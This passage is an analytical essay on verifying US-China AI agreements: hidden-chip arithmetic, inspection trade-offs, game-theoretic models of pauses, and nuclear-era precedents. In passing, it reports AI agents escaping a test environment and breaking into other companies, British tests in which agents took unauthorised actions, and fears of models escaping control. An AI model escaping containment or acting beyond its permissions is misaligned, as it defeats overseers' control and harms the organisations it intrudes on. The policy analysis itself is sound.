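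In 1961 McCloy wanted inspectors to check the forces a state kept as well as those it destroyed. The equivalent for AI is to check that a state has no undeclared chips.

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a government hides 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but in practice achieves 40 per cent of that. The time needed to reach the limit is

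10²⁶ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

MIRI puts the cost of 16 such chips at roughly $500,000 in 2025, which gives an idea of what a secret programme would cost.

| Undeclared chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | $31 million |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | $310 million |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | $3.1 billion |

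A government could easily afford the chips in the middle row. Inspectors would have most of a year to find 10,000 chips but only a month to find 100,000, though the larger group would be much easier to spot.

Hidden chips matter more when countries do less training openly. If each country openly trains models on a million chips, another 10,000 add only 1 per cent, but if both have stopped training, the same 10,000 let one of them build a model that the other has promised not to build. Hidden missiles likewise became more important as declared arsenals shrank. A country that cheats on AI has an advantage over one that hides missiles, because a model trained in secret can later run on the declared chips too.

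A stricter limit on training would make the problem worse. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 chips could perform in about three days and 16 chips in five years. This helps explain why the draft would move every group of more than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. A well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways of finding illegal training or secret data centres and separates those that need the suspected country's consent from those that do not. The methods that do not need consent are the most useful against hidden chips. IFP recommends satellite images, infrared sensors, spies, intercepted communications and records of chip sales. It expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments want a deal before the new devices are ready. Sales records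 would help only with chips that passed through companies willing to share their records, so Washington would know less about chips that China makes for itself, the same difficulty Stassen had with the Soviet arsenal in 1957.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more encouraging, concluding from the nuclear record that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that arms control has managed before. It recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers that governments could use to close the gaps once they had the political will.

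### What a visit could expose

The transparency-security trade-off is potentially worse for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector who found a Soviet missile in 1962 would have learned its location but could not have taken the missile. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A visit to a data centre could also reveal training methods, customers' data, flaws that a hacker could exploit, and whether and how the armed forces use the model.

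MIRI's draft treaty would be highly intrusive. Large training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the treaty's technical staff could read the code and data under supervision. The draft also recognises a last-resort right to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence. This is meant to deter cheating, but a list of declared data centres would then also serve as a list of targets.

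Privacy-preserving computation could limit what inspectors learn. As Lawfare describes it, one country runs an agreed program on its own secret data, then shows the other the result and evidence that it used the right program and data. China could, for example, show that a model had failed a pathogen-design test without handing over the model. Amodo suggests checking, among other things, that certain chips only serve existing models or that a training run follows an agreed plan. The model weights, training data and test questions would stay secret.

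*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses the trade-off and the difficulty of proving a negative. One scheme it outlines would put simple verification devices in data centres and run the confidential calculations in a separate data centre that both sides had checked. The devices would serve the same purpose as the neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty. But each government would have to rely on equipment inside its rival's data centres. With the devices in China, American officials would worry about Chinese tampering, and Chinese officials would worry that the devices were sending secrets to Washington.

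Even perfect devices could verify activity only where they are installed. Military data centres would be the hardest case. If the treaty exempted them, a government could legally use them for training that is banned elsewhere, but including them would require the armed forces to accept foreign equipment. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons would face severe political obstacles. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile bases only in the late 1980s, when it had a large arsenal and a leader willing to overrule his generals.

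### Who slows down first

Asked whether the United States would pause AI if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance answered, "I don't know", explaining that China might not also pause (AI Frontiers, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). House Speaker Mike Johnson was firmer in September 2026, saying that the United States would lose its lead if it adopted a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

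Chinese advisers have also rejected a slowdown. Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". His view may not be typical. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts.

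American export controls make the order of steps harder to agree on. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. There is a serious argument for combining the two, since a country with a bigger lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken. But Beijing would be accepting a slowdown on top of restrictions that already hold it back. In 1964, the Romanian delegate made a similar complaint about percentage cuts. IFP's recommendations have the same difficulty, because IFP wants Washington to tighten chip controls and also to prepare verification measures with Beijing.

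The United States could relax its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues against this because a government that takes up safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The exchange would also be lopsided, because Washington could not take back chips after China had installed them, while Beijing could drop a safety measure at any time. In the North Korean talks, by contrast, giving up plutonium was the harder step to undo.

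Baker and colleagues suggest a bargain that would be easier to enforce. If the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it could block military uses without banning sales to whole countries. It could also check China's compliance for as long as the chips were running. Beijing might still refuse, since chips that report their activities to Washington could be used to spy on China or pressure it.

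### Compute growth during a pause

Even if both countries stop and neither cheats, the agreement may get harder to enforce each month, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up because it would have less and less to copy.

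In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more chips a follower has if it secretly restarts. It would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

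Gan then works out when each government would find cheating worthwhile. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability p of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

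1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which means p must be at least 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to achieve the same 32 per cent. Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the main example, the cost passes that limit when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Version of the example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
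|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Both do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

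The pause in this example is meant to last three years. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold until a side that cheated no longer had time to catch up before the planned restart. Cheaper monitoring would also let a pause begin between a leader and a follower with equal compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in a scenario called Plan A, in which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan's results suggest that five years would be too long unless monitoring became much cheaper or the terms much better.

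The dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them. The direction of the effect is more convincing, since more chips do shorten the time needed for a secret programme. The model also understates some difficulties. Its monitoring costs include resources but not the secrets that inspection reveals. And although a 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, few defence ministries would accept a 68 per cent chance that a rival who cheated anyway would succeed.

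In the model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a treaty that froze both countries' total compute would stop the shrinking. But the chips used for frontier training also run hospital software and customers' chatbots, so a freeze would cost both economies far more than a halt to frontier training.

### Narrow agreements

Incident notice is the narrow option closest to ready, because both governments agreed in September to create a channel. An online proposal, logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, gives examples of what it might cover: an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a powerful model, or a compromised AI that attacks infrastructure in several countries. To make notice a legal duty, the governments would have to agree on such a list, a deadline and a point of contact. The 1963 hotline is an encouraging but imperfect precedent,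 because a duty to report, unlike a hotline, depends on a government's willingness to admit an embarrassing failure.

A treaty on human control of nuclear weapons could be very short. The US and Chinese presidents adopted the principle in 2024, and neither country would have to give anything up. Nobody could verify compliance, but the Outer Space Treaty also relied on weak checks. Secretly violating the treaty would bring little obvious advantage, since a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The treaty would make the promise harder to abandon quietly, but it would not affect the development of frontier AI.

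Sheehan favours exchanges on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. He calls this "AI safety in parallel", with each country acting for its own reasons, and regards binding agreements as a bonus. But learning to test for an ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. That rule is sensible when the numbers are known, but officials will rarely know them beforehand.

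These exchanges could prepare for a treaty without needing one. IFP suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small groups of chips and win prizes for cheating without being caught. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two AI institutes could run a similar experiment in a data centre that holds no secrets.

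### Broad agreements

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter on slowing AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter, which eventually had more than 1,300 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research needed to build better ones.

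The letter calls for the ability to slow down later but does not specify how much or when. IFP proposes a definition in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and a company that crossed the threshold would move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. This would be less drastic than a halt but harder to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has closed more easily than they can tell safety research from the forbidden kind. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a polite word for pausing. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, thought that companies and other groups might not take up the idea until one of the two governments signalled interest.

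MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence, prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, and restrict research into better algorithms and chips. About 30 models had already exceeded ten times that training limit by 2025. An Executive Council, starting with the United States and China, would decide by unanimous vote, so each could veto a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. This would let a suspected violator block the visit that might expose it, whereas Baruch had refused to let the veto protect violators. A member could leave with twelve months' notice.

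MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests they start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. This resembles the small matching steps of the 2007 deal with North Korea, which worked until the parties reached a step that required intrusive inspection.

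| Option | Closest precedent | What the record predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Hotline, 1963 | Likely to become binding if both sides can define an incident, but they may report selectively |
| Human control of nuclear use | Ban on weapons in space, 1963 to 1967 | Could become binding soon, with little effect on AI development |
| Shared testing | Geneva experts, 1958 | Feasible without a treaty, and useful if both sides can check the data |
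| Paced development | START, 1991 | Possible only after both sides accept inspection of the chips they keep, probably after years of talks |
| MIRI's draft | The disarmament drafts of 1962 | Very unlikely without a major change in what both leaders want |

These predictions assume that features that helped earlier treaties, such as observable limits and inspection rules settled in advance, would help here too. A crisis could improve the odds of the broad options, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban, but even then Kennedy and Khrushchev chose the version that needed no inspectors.

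### Where the nuclear comparison may mislead

Governments built the nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies are building frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies may give too little weight to national interests, and a government that signs a treaty must make them obey it. The difference is smaller than it may seem, because both governments already control some of what AI companies do. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay part of another release. China already requires companies to register and test many models. Private development may even help with verification, because people who build AI can warn the public about its dangers, as more than a thousand did in a letter, and Soviet weapons designers probably could not have done the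 same.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that software can be copied. Inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile and know that it was gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. A treaty that reduced the number of existing models, as INF reduced missiles, would therefore be nearly impossible to verify, so negotiators would have to concentrate on chips and future training. Copies also spread beyond the two governments. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models anyone can download are about eight months behind the leaders, so a ban on a particular ability may come too late if developers have already released a model that has it.

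AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. START took more than five years to negotiate. According to IFP, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and if that continued for five years, the length would grow almost 400-fold. A treaty that fixed its limits at the start of the talks would be obsolete by the time the two countries signed it. MIRI proposes a technical body that can update the limits, subject to a veto by either country. Because the rules could tighten after signing, the veto might be the only reason the governments agreed, but it would also let either of them keep an outdated limit in place.

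The strongest reason to expect more from an AI agreement than from nuclear disarmament is that both countries may fear the technology itself, whereas Khrushchev did not worry that his missiles would escape and act on their own. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites British tests in which agents built on American models took 19 unauthorised actions. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), from a security institute in Geneva, describes the major powers as starting to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. A government that believed its own secret model might escape its control would have less reason to cheat and would want its rival to be careful too.

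Yet shared fear can also weaken an agreement. In one version of Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if they complete a three-year pause. If the follower cheats early, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. A treaty between frightened governments would therefore need some penalty for cheating other than a return to the race.
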